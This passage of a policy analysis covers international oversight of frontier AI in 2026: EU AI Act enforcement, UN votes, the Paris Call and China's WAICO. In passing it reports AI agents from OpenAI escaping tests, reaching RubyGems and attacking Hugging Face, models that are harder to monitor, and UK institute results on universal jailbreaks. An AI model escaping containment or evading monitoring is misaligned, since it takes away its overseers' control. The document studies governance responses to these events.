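Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for supervision in any jurisdiction, because inspectors who read a model's logs need those logs to show what the model did.

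In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

#### How much a fine would hurt

Based on its 2025 figures, OpenAI's maximum fine would be a little under €400 million, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. That is far more than California is likely to collect in civil penalties by counting incidents, but the maximum is 3 percent of a year's turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. A developer that gained a month's extra revenue by skipping a test could gain more than it paid in fines, even if the Commission caught it every time and imposed the maximum.

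In the earlier example of developers A and B, skipping tests was unprofitable once the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeded the gain. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a fine of 3 percent of turnover deters only a company that expects to gain less than 1.5 percent of turnover by skipping them. A ban from the European market is a much more serious threat, especially a long one. But ZDFheute reported in October that nobody in Brussels was considering a ban.

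### Models that escape before anyone sells them

The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the EU's AI Act "product legislation". The Act uses concepts such as placing a product on the market, which fit a faulty toaster better than a model that isn't for sale but has broken into somebody's server. Gori says experts haven't agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing.

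Commission officials and people familiar with the planned cases have given three different accounts of when the AI Act applies. The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

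I find the second answer the weakest. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and breaking into another company's computers isn't obviously supply. The first answer is better for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, because the developer should have been managing its risks all along. But it doesn't clearly help with an experimental model that never goes on sale. The third has the advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe and have promised, by signing the Code, to manage those models' risks during development.

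A court may have to decide. If it sides with the companies, the Commission could still supervise products but would have little power over the stage at which several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. Apollo Research made a similar point about outside evaluators who see only the finished model. Lawmakers could fix this by making the duties depend on the training run, as the draft treaty on superintelligence does.

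### Staff, access and pressure from the United States

The Commission gets much of its information from the companies. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Virkkunen said in November that she had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

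In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three non-profit groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told ZDFheute that the responsible unit in the AI Office needs many more people and much more technical expertise.

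Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding its AI Office, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission was building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. The Commission has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. In November, its *Call for participants* asked experts for advice on evaluators working inside companies. These measures won't help much if the Office can't hire people who understand frontier models. Hiring them may be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic want the same people and can pay more.

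Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the legal powers are already sufficient. He told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run independent evaluations and restrict dangerous models, but needs political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. Pandit thinks even a market ban has a limit, because a company can say it has shut down the banned model and is now using another.

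Access also depends on the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests the most important models, but it waited months for access because of a temporary American export ban, according to ZDFheute. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. Under the AI Act, the EU can punish a company that refuses to hand over a model, but it can't make the US government allow the export.

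Another official told AFP, the news agency behind the ZDFheute report, that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions further. By early December the Commission was apparently preparing to go ahead anyway. If it delays the cases until January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it gave in to pressure or needed more time to read the replies.

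Delay is the easiest criticism to measure. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal had no rules designed for models like ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Five years is quicker than the nine the IAEA took to reach its first inspection, but the EU already had institutions that could pass and enforce a law.

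### A treaty on human rights with no inspectors

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge serious harm, and consider whether any uses need a moratorium or a ban.

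The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country can either apply the Convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures" that achieve the Convention's purpose. A government could meet this requirement with fairly mild rules for its own developers, but it must declare which option it has chosen.

Countries don't have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security, and the Convention doesn't cover national defence at all. It also excludes most research on systems that aren't yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. That exception could matter if an agent escaped and stole people's personal data, but a government would have to act on it, not the Council of Europe.

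The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among those that signed the treaty on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 no signatory had ratified it, so it was not yet in force. Signing commits a country to much less than ratifying does, so the United States did not accept the treaty's duties by signing it.

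Even when in force, the Convention has no inspectors and no power to fine a developer. Member governments meet, report on what they have done and discuss problems. The Convention sets broad standards for governments and leaves the rest of the five powers to them. Its main advantage over the AI Act is that countries outside Europe can join and have a say.

### The network of public testers

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, home to several leading developers, was not among them.

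In their first joint exercise, the members tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and found that small differences in how institutes set up the same test could change the score. A treaty based on capability thresholds would depend on institutes getting consistent results. If one country's testers find that a model can break into networks and another's find that it can't, the developer will cite the second result.

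A second exercise tested two more downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, to see whether their safeguards worked as well outside English. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for problems such as leaking private information and helping with fraud. In the first two exercises, the institutes could use the published weights without a developer's permission. Joint tests of a model with secret weights would require the developer to trust every institute that took part.

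The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Two of its members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The new names are a better fit for bodies that measure models than for bodies that decide whether models are safe enough.

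#### What the British institute learned from one test

The UK AI Security Institute has tested how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any dangerous question in a given field. Its December 2025 report compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model in this way on questions about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second.

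So breaking the safeguards took about 40 times as much expert time as before, but the institute reported that it had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A developer could have tested its own model the same way, but it would have had trouble testing its rivals' unreleased models, and customers would have had less reason to believe its results.

The comparison has limits. One skilled team took seven hours, and another might have been faster. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the problem. The result also doesn't cover models whose weights are public.

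The British institute can do this work only because developers give it access. It has no legal right to a model and can't stop a release. The Commission also relied on voluntary access in 2026, before the AI Office's powers began. OpenAI offered it access to a new model while European officials were still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But unlike the institute, the Commission was due to gain legal powers, and Regnier said it would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once it could enforce the Act.

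An international tester could combine the British institute's experience with the AI Office's legal rights. The two already belong to the same network, but the Commission can't simply lend its powers to a foreign institute. It can appoint independent experts for an evaluation under the Act, which is probably the easiest way for it to use skills its own staff lack.

### How far the European case generalises

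The EU shows that states can delegate real powers over AI developers to a body that none of them controls alone. France, for example, has given the Commission the power to supervise Mistral AI, a French frontier developer. But the member states had been making and enforcing shared laws for decades before the AI Act was proposed, and they already had a common court to settle disputes. The UN has no comparable authority over companies.

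Most of the frontier developers that the Commission supervises are American. European governments gave up some control over Mistral, but their main gain was more influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By contrast, the United States would have to let other countries inspect its most valuable companies if it joined an international oversight body, so the European case provides little evidence that it would agree.

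Smaller groups of countries could copy part of the EU's approach by making testing a condition of selling in their markets and sharing one team of testers, which would be cheaper than each building its own. Their threat to withhold market access would be weaker, though, because a developer could more easily do without a few small countries than without the EU. And as with the EU, banning sales wouldn't stop a company from training the same model in California and using it there.

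Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the AI Act makes developers more careful. A fall in reported incidents could mean that companies had improved their security or that they were reporting fewer of them. The Commission could learn more by comparing companies' reports with its own test results and with accounts from whistleblowers and victims of attacks.

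## What states have agreed and voted for

Outside the EU, governments have mostly signed declarations, appointed a panel of scientists and argued over a UN resolution. A government that publicly endorses a text has at least decided that it can accept the wording, so these texts and votes are some guide to what states will agree to.

States have so far accepted very little supervision. By early December 2026, none had used any of these texts to let an international body inspect a developer or halt its work. The table places each text on the scale of five powers, from informing to halting.

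| Text or vote | Date | Supporters | Absent or opposed | Power given to an international body | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Countries that Britain didn't invite | Inform | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | None | None |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | | Inform, through a future panel | None |
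| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 61 countries, including China | US and Britain | None | None |
| Appointment of the UN Scientific Panel | 12 February 2026 | 117 countries | US and Paraguay | Inform | Fills a UN body, with no duties for developers |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the US and China | | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, later about 30 countries | US and China, plus Britain and France at the launch | None yet, but signatories want a body that sets standards and enables verification | None |
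| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | US, China, Google and Meta | None, since national authorities would supervise | None |
| Bridgetown call | 23 November 2026 | Participants in a summit in Barbados | | None, but they want talks on a framework | None |
| Second Committee vote | 24 or 25 November 2026 | 79 countries | 57 countries, including the US and Norway | Nothing new | None, and the full Assembly still has to vote |

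### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that signed its declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They backed a shared scientific report on the risks but set no limits on developers.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" if it helped non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed, but China did not. Companies made the firmest promises in Seoul, agreeing to publish safety frameworks.

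The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported that 61 countries signed the final statement and that the American and British governments refused. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes China, India and Brazil. This wider group made vaguer promises, such as to keep addressing the risks of AI to the integrity of information.

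India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where dozens of countries signed another voluntary declaration. The United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, but each signed only one of the two in between. None of the four declarations restricts what a developer may train.

### A panel that reports and a forum that talks

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General Guterres, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no representation in seven major early initiatives on AI governance (cited in Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Most of the 118 were poorer countries.

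In its 2024 report, the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It put off the idea of an agency with powers to verify and enforce, to be revisited if the risks grew. That September the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, in which states promised to start work on both the panel and the dialogue.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. The United States later demanded a vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. Its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

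The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China.

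The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it could object to the panel appointments but couldn't stop them. Most of the countries that voted were willing to overrule the leading AI power to get an independent source of information. They gave up almost nothing by doing so, because the panel has no authority over their companies.

Guterres said the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve until February 2029 and summarise existing research in an annual report, but they can't demand a company's documents or test its models. They depend on what developers choose to disclose, and they wrote in their preliminary report of July that governments do too. When the panel published its first thematic brief in September, Guterres invited outside experts to contribute, including people at frontier developers and safety institutes, according to elbalad.news' *في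 أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but the developers can decline.

Governments that support the panel also want different things from it. After the February vote, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, as a core issue. Britain's representative wanted the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. If the panel spent most of its time on capacity-building, it would have less time to study dangerous models.

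The Global Dialogue gives every government a place to discuss AI, including those that weren't invited to Bletchley, but it doesn't supervise anyone. It met in Geneva in July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. In November, Zambia complained that nobody had secured the funds poorer countries would need to participate properly in the second meeting.

### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order every member state to accept AI inspectors. It could do so only if it decided that AI threatened international peace and none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed the order.

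The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. The Council can't impose an AI inspectorate while the two countries disagree, though it can still hear evidence.

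China's position is also easier to state than to carry out. Its representative asked for limits in general terms and did not say whether China would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. No government has yet had to vote on whether to allow such inspections.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

A year before the Security Council briefing, the journalist Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at a high-level UN meeting in New York. It is an appeal from scientists and other public figures, not an agreement between states. They warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that nobody may build or use AI to do, and to find a way to enforce them.

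By early December, governments had not reached such an agreement and had less than a month left to do so. None of the texts they had signed that autumn listed forbidden capabilities or uses. The United States and China came closest in November 2024, when their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way for either country to check compliance.

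The appeal's supporters want much more than states have offered. If governments banned models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission, for example, somebody would need the power to test models for that ability and the power to stop work on any that had it. Governments could agree on the wording of a ban fairly quickly and then spend years negotiating those two powers.

The UN's work on weapons suggests how far a deadline can slip. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 on weapons that choose their own targets. A few days before the November vote, states postponed UN discussions of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

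### The call for a new institution

The Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched in September contains the most ambitious request a large group of governments has made. Its signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds. Setting standards ranks second on the scale of powers. Verification might mean inspection, or only helping national regulators check their own companies. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. This suggests that he has inspectors in mind, though other signatories may not.

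The signatories didn't ask for an institution that could authorise or halt a model. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would start a discussion, but the company could meanwhile keep training unless its own government stopped it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also notes that the signatories didn't propose slowing AI development, although Amodei and Altman had called for that earlier that month.

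The Call also asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but outsiders can't rely on a requirement that a company sets for itself. The company could drop it a year later, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Governments would have to pass laws to make the testing mandatory, and in the Call they promised only to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

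#### Who has signed

News reports give different numbers of signatories because some count people and others count countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. The 22 included both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Nine more countries signed shortly afterwards, according to *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* (The Independent Singapore), which brings the total to about 30.

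The thirty countries make up less than a sixth of the UN's members. They matter less to developers than the United States and China, which are not among them, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Of the first signatories, only the European Commission could already order OpenAI to hand over documents under a law written for AI. The others would mainly have to use access to their markets as leverage.

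#### What has happened since

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, held an online meeting on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), though attending didn't commit a country to signing. Experts from interested countries will now discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

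Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical suggestion, a pilot scheme in which countries share reports of AI incidents, including near misses. Airlines already study near misses this way. The scheme would only provide information, but it could start without a treaty. It would have been useful in 2026, when most governments had no regular way to learn the details of OpenAI's losses of control.

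Britain wasn't among the first signatories, but it is working with countries that were. On 12 November it agreed with Norway to cooperate on the international governance of AI and other subjects, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

In November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, instead asked governments and companies to sign a single document. Six governments did so on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. The ten companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

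The signatories made commitments in three areas.

- **Testing.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository.
- **Responsibility.** Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation.
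- **Warnings.** Signatories will share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, with early warning systems to flag them.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies also promised to build ways to shut down their models. This is the only mention of halting in the autumn texts, and it leaves the company in control of any shutdown. The ability to shut down a model would also help only if the company knew it had a problem, and OpenAI didn't know during the attack on Hugging Face.

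A standard format would be an improvement if companies used it, because outsiders could see whether two test scores were comparable. But each developer could still decide that an embarrassing result was too sensitive to publish.

The commitment on responsibility shows how much independence these governments want to keep. A company in Canada would answer to Canadian authorities, and a company in France to French and European ones. No international body would check whether those authorities did their job, as one would under jurisdictional certification. Japan took part in the meeting but isn't on the official list of signatories. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

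The French presidency gave no timetable for the commitments and no penalties for breaking them. CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the Red Lines appeal, told Stanciuc's outlet that the Paris Call lacked strong enforcement. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

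Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also attended and said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so he could raise AI there with both governments, which the Paris Call didn't include.

On 23 November, participants at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for talks on a framework for managing AI risks. The call might lead to the common framework that Guterres wants by 2027, but so far it is only a request to negotiate, and nobody has settled what powers the framework would create.

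### Why 57 countries voted against a UN resolution

The largest split came in late November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic subjects, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, dates the vote to 25 November and reports 47 abstentions. Russia's mission to the UN dates it to 24 November, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42 abstentions.

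Russia presented the draft as support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Under its 13 points, the UN would have a central role in discussions of non-military AI. States would also try to stop a handful of companies and countries from monopolising AI, and would give developing countries more access to it, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the states that voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

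None of this would let anyone inspect a developer. The states were arguing about access to technology and about who shapes the UN's discussions.

The opponents gave mostly procedural reasons. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had properly discussed the subject there. Canada said its objections, which Australia and New Zealand shared, were also mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.

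Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such reasons as tricks to delay important decisions. He said Western countries had mainly resisted the parts about sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop. A government that wanted to protect its companies' technology would have good reason to use procedure as an excuse.

The February vote counts against his explanation, though. The EU, Canada, Australia and Norway all welcomed the same panel nine months earlier, when nobody was trying to add to its mandate. At least one supporter of the Russian draft also shared part of the EU's concern. Mexico voted for the draft but asked the other members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

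Who sponsored the resolution probably mattered as well. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that also called for helping developing countries gain access to AI, and 140 states backed it, according to Vedomosti. Russia's similar proposal in 2026 got 79 votes. Mills reports that by then China was also promoting its own UN-centred plan for AI rules, "Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision", which it had published in October.

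The 57 states that voted against the Russian draft did not all oppose international oversight. Norway voted against it two months after joining Finland in a call for UN members to explore a new institution with a role in verification. Canada and Australia had also signed that call. China had not signed it, but voted for the Russian draft, which would put fewer constraints on Chinese developers.

The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December and had not voted when Mills reported on the split on 2 December. The Assembly usually deals with the committee's drafts together. In 2024 it adopted 39 resolutions on the committee's recommendation, eight of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. Every UN member has a seat in both the committee and the Assembly, so the result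 is likely to be similar. Even if adopted, the resolution would be a recommendation that states could ignore.

### How much a signature is worth

A government's signature is useful evidence that it means to keep a promise only if sincere governments are much more likely to sign than others. Suppose half of all governments would keep a promise about AI testing. If the promise has no legal force, nearly all governments can safely sign it, so say 95 percent of the sincere ones do and 80 percent of the others. A signature should then raise an observer's estimate that the government is sincere from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

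If signing instead obliged a government to admit inspectors within a year, perhaps 70 percent of the sincere governments would still sign, but only 10 percent of the others. The same observer could then be 88 percent confident that a government that signed was sincere. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a short list of signatures on a demanding text can be better evidence than a long list on an easy one.

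Most signatories also have little to give up. Iceland, for example, has no frontier developer, so it can promise to have frontier models tested without upsetting a powerful company at home. If 30 countries made this promise and only one had a frontier developer, the other 29 could keep it without doing anything, and the compliance rate would be 97 percent even if the country with the developer broke it.

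A new government may not feel bound by what its predecessor signed. The United States signed the AI summit declarations in Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign the Paris summit statement three weeks after President Trump took office.

It is often hard to tell whether a signatory has broken a vague promise. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish findings that aren't sensitive, but they didn't define "sensitive" or set a date. A company that publishes one harmless test result in 2028 could claim to have complied.

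Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that an agreement without regulators to follow it up would never work, because such agreements hadn't worked before. Companies have a slightly better record of keeping their own promises. Most of those that promised safety frameworks in Seoul published one, but voluntary promises have been much less reliable at getting companies to do something expensive.

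A binding treaty doesn't guarantee compliance, as Iraq and North Korea showed, but it can give inspectors a chance to catch a breach. Nobody would be able to notice if a signatory of the Paris Call kept a dangerous test result to itself.

A missing signature is also weak evidence of a government's intentions. Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and wasn't among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, but its AI Security Institute tests frontier models more thoroughly than most signatories could. A government's spending, its laws and the outsiders it lets in are better guides to its intentions. Wong's pilot scheme would be a modest test of them, because a country that joined would have to give other governments details of its own failures.

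## National sovereignty and shared oversight

Governments invoke sovereignty to argue both for and against international oversight of AI. The United States, home to most frontier developers, refuses to give an international body authority over them. Countries without frontier developers reply that foreign companies already make decisions for them, and that shared oversight would give them back some control.

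Computing power for AI is distributed very unequally among countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent. This concentration limits how much an inspectorate could see.

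| Members of the inspectorate | Share of this computing power on their territory |
|---|---|
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% |
| Every country except China | 85% |
| Every country | 100% |

The estimate leaves out undiscovered clusters, and computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Countries outside the leading two also have some influence that the table doesn't show. The EU can threaten to shut a developer out of its market. According to the same report, three companies each hold at least 80 percent of the world market for one step in making AI chips. Two of them, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, are outside both the United States and mainland China. The Netherlands signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for a new institution. But refusing to sell chip-making machines to a country that rejected inspectors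 would be drastic, and ASML would lose a lot of money.

### The American case

When the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to AP. She added that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit the same month.

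Trump gave another reason in September, after three days of talks in Washington with China's president, Xi Jinping. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

#### Does the UN have a mandate?

The objection about the UN's mandate is weak when applied to the panel, which assesses evidence and sets no rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that the UN should have regulated AI worldwide under Articles 1 and 13 of its Charter. Article 13 requires the General Assembly to initiate studies and make recommendations, and the work of a scientific panel falls well within that role.

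Lovelace would have a better case against an inspectorate with compulsory powers. But the General Assembly can't impose one, and the United States could veto any attempt by the Security Council to do so. An inspectorate would therefore need a treaty, and any country that ratified the treaty would itself be giving the inspectors their mandate.

#### Would authoritarian governments gain influence?

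This is a reasonable worry about any organisation in which each government has one vote, but how serious it is depends on the voting rules. The draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, would let the United States block almost any decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked for decades with Russia and China on its Board.

Votes in an international body may matter less than access to secrets. An inspector from a rival country could take home details of an American model even if that country lost every vote. The United States could insist on approving the inspectors, as states do with nuclear inspectors, or on inspection methods that reveal less about the model.

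Lovelace's argument also counts against the later US talks with China, because an authoritarian government has half the seats in a two-country arrangement. And if democracies stay out of larger bodies, authoritarian governments will have more influence in them.

#### Would the United States lose its lead?

Trump said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate of about seven months.

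Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and outside testing delays each new model by two months. The lead would fall to five months if only American companies had to wait, but it would stay at seven if Chinese companies had to wait as well. The United States would therefore not lose its lead just because an agreement that applied equally to both countries slowed releases.

Leaks are a bigger problem. If inspectors learned something that saved a Chinese developer three months of work, the American lead would fall from seven months to four even though both countries had kept the agreement. That makes Trump's reluctance to "open it up" the strongest American objection, but it applies mainly to inspections that reveal too much. China, by contrast, would object that a freeze would keep it seven months behind.

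US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That lead may well help American defenders, but it doesn't protect against an American model that gets out of control.

The US government rejects giving another government, or a group of them, a say in decisions such as taking a model offline. It does not object to state power over developers as such, and in 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline.

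### China's case and its new organisation

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and it voted for both the scientific panel and the Russian resolution that divided the UN in November. Xi called in July for a "just and equitable" system and warned against "overstretching the national security concept". The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets this as a rebuke of American policy. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds, and Xi argues that one country shouldn't decide what technology others may have.

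China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at a 2025 summit of Asian and Pacific countries, saying that it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement for WAICO, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

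Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO will:

- match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it;
- help members build up their own skills;
- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source software;
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions would not let it inspect a developer, authorise a model or halt work on one, so its strongest power is to help set standards. China therefore gives up almost no control over its own companies by joining.

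China has no formal veto in WAICO. The Council, made up of the member states, tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough. China could lose such a vote, but as founder, host and main supplier of technology, it will probably have far more influence than its single vote gives it.

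Companies can also help fund WAICO if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's work. A developer might therefore help fund the body that writes the standards it has to meet. The Council would have to watch for any distortion itself, since the agreement doesn't provide for a separate supervisor.

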